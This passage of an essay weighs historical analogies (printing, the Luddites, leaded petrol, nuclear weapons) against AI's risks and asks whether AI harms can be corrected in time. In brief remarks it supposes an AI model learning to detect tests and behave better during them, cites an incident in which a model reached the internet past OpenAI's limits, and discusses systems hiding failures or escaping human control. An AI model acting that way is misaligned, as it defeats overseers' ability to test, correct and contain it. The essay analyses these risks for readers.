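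Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and admitted it in 2015 after researchers had measured exhaust on the road. Regulators could then have the problem fixed because engineers had written the deceptive software and could remove it. If an AI model learned during training to do the same, developers could not simply delete the behaviour, because nobody would have written it as code.

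The last difference is that some harms might be impossible to undo. Gates worries that AI will help people with little skill act on information about biological weapons. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. Kapoor and Narayanan reject comparisons with nuclear weapons because governments can track enriched uranium, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals can match the best systems within months. They conclude that trying to keep AI out of dangerous hands would be costly and unreliable.

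They have a good argument against relying on such bans, but it also implies that the danger is greater. Bostrom's worst case was a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from common materials. If AI ever gave ordinary people comparable power, the main reason for alarm would be that there is nothing like uranium to control.

The two sides also answer somewhat different questions. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor try to describe the median outcome, the middle of the range of possibilities, and give no probabilities. But a technology can have a good median outcome and a terrible average one, as in Königs's example of a technology with a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the most likely future, and a reader who fully accepted their account could still think the risk far too high.

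Kapoor and Narayanan reply that acting on unlikely dangers has drawbacks too. They ask for stronger justification when a government restricts something before harm has occurred, burdens companies that are not causing the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Germany's reactor closures show that precaution can do real harm. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response from a group that expects much faster change, disputes six of their theses. It denies that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the risk through *control* (limits imposed from outside) without *alignment* (the system itself pursuing what people intend).

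I think the dispute over control matters more than the one over speed. If outside limits work, even a badly behaved system does limited damage and people can try again. The September incident is evidence for both positions, because OpenAI's limits failed and OpenAI then stopped and made them stronger. It is weak evidence about what would happen with a system capable enough to hide the failure.

### Whether technology is one category

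Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, objects to the argument from history because she thinks "technology" is too broad a category to predict anything. A plough, a hair clip, a computer virus and a glucose monitor for people with diabetes are all technology, but they have little in common except that somebody used knowledge to make them. Some were made to cause harm. She adds that optimists tend to leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, which governments have restricted without obviously holding the world back.

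Elmore says that classing AI with weapons, or with "alien minds" once it matches human abilities, would be just as accurate as classing it with ploughs. Anyone who chooses ploughs has to explain why that class gives better forecasts. She applies the same objection to people who dislike new things in general, since no outcome of AI could prove that technology was good or bad all along.

One reply is that a rule can be useful without being universal. Most people treat lying as wrong while accepting that it is occasionally right, so they look for good reasons before they lie. A belief that technology is usually good could work the same way, as long as evidence about a particular invention can override it. Elmore's argument does not refute this modest version. But this version only requires critics of a technology to give their reasons first, and people worried about AI have already done so.

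Another reply is that a broad class contains more cases, so an estimate from it is more reliable. This is true when the cases resemble the new one, but a doctor estimating a patient's chance of surviving a bone marrow transplant would not improve her estimate by adding tooth extractions to her sample. Elmore's own alternatives have the opposite weakness of too few cases. Humans have never met an alien mind, for example, so putting AI in that class shows how unfamiliar it is but gives no rate of success or failure.

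### What the failure of protest shows

Transformer's June 2026 article *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* uses history differently, to argue that opponents of AI will probably not succeed. It starts with Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe near Venice who asked the city's ruler in the early 1470s to act against the printing press. He complained that cheap books were corrupting young girls with Ovid and that printers were ruining scribes, but the ruler ignored him.

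The article's main example is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The active Luddites never numbered more than the low thousands, in an industry that employed up to a million people. They were mostly skilled workers who had served seven-year apprenticeships, and they had little support elsewhere because most people stood to gain from cheaper cloth. The article predicts a similar split over AI, in which law students may hate software that does the work of junior lawyers but everyone else will like the lower fees.

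This is decent evidence that a new technology can spread over the protests of the workers it replaces, but weaker evidence that it can spread over protest in general. Public movements and regulators have stopped technologies that a single trade could not. Germany closed its reactors after decades of opposition, and many countries have banned human cloning.

A technology can also spread without doing good. Leaded petrol spread to nearly every car in the United States within about ten years, despite Yandell Henderson's objections, and asbestos spread for most of a century. Someone who knew only that the critics of those products had lost would not know about the damage the products did.

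The article reports the best evidence for this distinction. The Luddites were right about how the machines would affect their own lives, even though their great-grandchildren were better off. After they lost, British productivity and profits grew, but wages and living standards did not rise with them for roughly three decades before the 1840s, a period economic historians call *Engels' Pause*. A weaver who was 25 in 1810 would have been 55 by the time ordinary workers saw much of the gain.

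Transformer acknowledges that AI could differ from past technologies. The people it threatens include lawyers, writers and accountants, who are more numerous than Venetian scribes and have more influence over politics and the press. The gap between losing old jobs and gaining new ones might be longer, or might never close. A reader's comment under the article argues that a scribe put out of work by printing could still find employers who wanted his ability to reason, whereas AI competes with that ability. The comment adds, correctly, that an alarm is not false merely because it sounds like an old one. Assuming that it is would repeat the mistake in the argument from coffee.

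Polls cannot settle whether AI is beneficial either. *AI: Loved Abroad, Doubted and Resisted at Home* (Parekh, 2026) reports a September survey of 34 countries for *The Economist*. Nearly nine in ten people in Nigeria and Vietnam said that AI would improve their lives, while opinion was least favourable in the United States and Europe. The backlash is therefore mostly Western so far, which makes it less likely to stop the technology. But the survey measured expectations, and people sometimes use a technology they would rather see gone. Many of the college students who would have paid to have TikTok removed from their campuses were using it.

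### AI against the conditions for correction

The history of past technologies suggests six conditions that help people correct a harm. AI meets some of them, though often for everyday harms but not catastrophic ones.

People need to see harm early. They notice fraud and hacking fairly quickly, but other effects have surprised them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that few observers expected chatbots' flattery to contribute to delusions in some users, while AI's widely predicted effect on elections had not materialised by 2025. The writer Derek Thompson, whom Kapoor and Narayanan answer in their May essay, argues that AI is unlike earlier general-purpose technologies because some of its risks are unknown even to its developers.

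It also helps if the harm arrives in small pieces. Nearly all of AI's harms so far have arrived this way, including frauds, hacks and jobs that young people did not get. Even the model that reached the internet caused a pause rather than a disaster. The harm from an engineered epidemic, or from a system that permanently escaped human control, would not arrive in small pieces.

It has been difficult to determine whether AI caused a particular harm, and this is usually harder than finding the cause of a car crash. When employers hire fewer young office workers, economists cannot easily tell how much of the decline is due to AI. A chatbot user who develops delusions may already have been ill.

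For most purposes, a customer can use an older model, ordinary software or a person instead. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers had to manage without them for under three weeks, until the company restored them on 1 July. The harder problem is competition between developers. A company that holds back a risky model may lose business to one that does not, much as a student who quits Instagram on their own loses touch with friends who stay.

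Some people and institutions can act, and in 2026 several did. OpenAI's September pause followed a two-week halt to some of its training in August, which Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). A presidential order in June called for a voluntary arrangement under which the US government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Kapoor and Narayanan had judged a rumoured version of that order fairly mild and thought it could give defenders time to prepare. According to a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order and the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models together amount in practice to a licensing system.

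Most of these powers apply only within one company or one country. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would commit governments to human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. His office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says that Britain will pursue the compact as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact is a proposal, whereas the Montreal Protocol bound countries to cut production on set dates. Gates told Axios that current politics make coordinated action exceptionally difficult. In his essay he writes that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, but does not expect one.

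The remaining condition is time, and how much there is depends on the harm. If AI changes most jobs over decades, governments can adjust taxes, schooling and benefits as they learn, although people who lose work in the meantime may never recover. Gates wants governments to tax AI and robots and to reserve some jobs for people, partly to gain that time. Defenders against hackers have much less time, and there might be none if an AI system permanently escaped human control.

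AI's everyday harms are closer to those of cars, which people could count and reduce over many years, but its possible catastrophes are more like those of nuclear missiles, where rivals have to cooperate and correct problems before a disaster happens.

### How people choose their analogies

People on every side of this debate choose comparisons that support their view. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) asks whether AI is an "alien mind" or close enough to past revolutions that they offer a road map. Either answer implies a forecast. Optimists mention printing, electricity and coffee, while alarmed people mention nuclear weapons, engineered germs and new species. Few people in either camp start by listing AI's features and then look for past cases that share them.

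Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, treats the word "normal" as a rhetorical choice. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have made clear that they were opposing talk of superintelligence. How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), remarks to a meeting of historians, makes the narrower claim that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". That can be true of how people take up chatbots at work and still not apply to an agent that breaks into a company's network.

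A conclusion can be true even if someone chose an analogy to suit it or had selfish motives for defending it. Barrett thinks that AI executives' talk of catastrophe distracts the public from the executives' own responsibility. He may be right about some of them, but the danger could still be real. Smokers were in danger whatever motives tobacco companies had for reassuring them, and those motives were self-serving.

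Gates rejects the comparison between AI and earlier changes in work, but he still uses other analogies. Axios reports that he wants an international organisation for AI with elements of nuclear inspection and aviation regulation. These positions are largely compatible, because the methods inspectors learned for counting warheads, or for investigating every air crash and sharing the findings, may work on AI. Borrowing those methods does not show whether AI will turn out as well as aviation.
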